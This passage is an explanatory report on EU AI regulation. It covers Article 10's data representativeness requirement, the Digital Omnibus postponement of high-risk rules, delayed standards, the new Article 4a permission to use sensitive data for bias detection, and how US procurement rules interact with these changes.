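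Article 10 comes closer than the US rules to specifying a reference distribution. It requires data that is sufficiently representative and has suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. For a triage program, that suggests data matching the patients who come to emergency departments, rather than an even split or the workforce. Representative data would not by itself prevent the kind of error in Wong's triage test.

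The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, so developers do not yet have to comply with them. The regulation took effect on July 27, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
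| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, lists the delays as 16 and 12 months. One reason for them was a shortage of technical standards on how developers can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

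The same amendment made it easier to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, when they could not detect a bias without it. The new Article 4a extends this permission to developers and users of other AI systems, under the same safeguards, including deletion of the data afterwards. The article states that it does not require anyone to check for bias. The change matters more for race than for gender, because EU data protection law does not list a person's sex among the sensitive categories.

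A company that sells the same model in the US and Europe may have to explain its corrections in both markets. The US budget office's memo lets agencies ask suppliers about any changes they made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Once Article 10 applies, those changes could include removing bias from training data for European customers.
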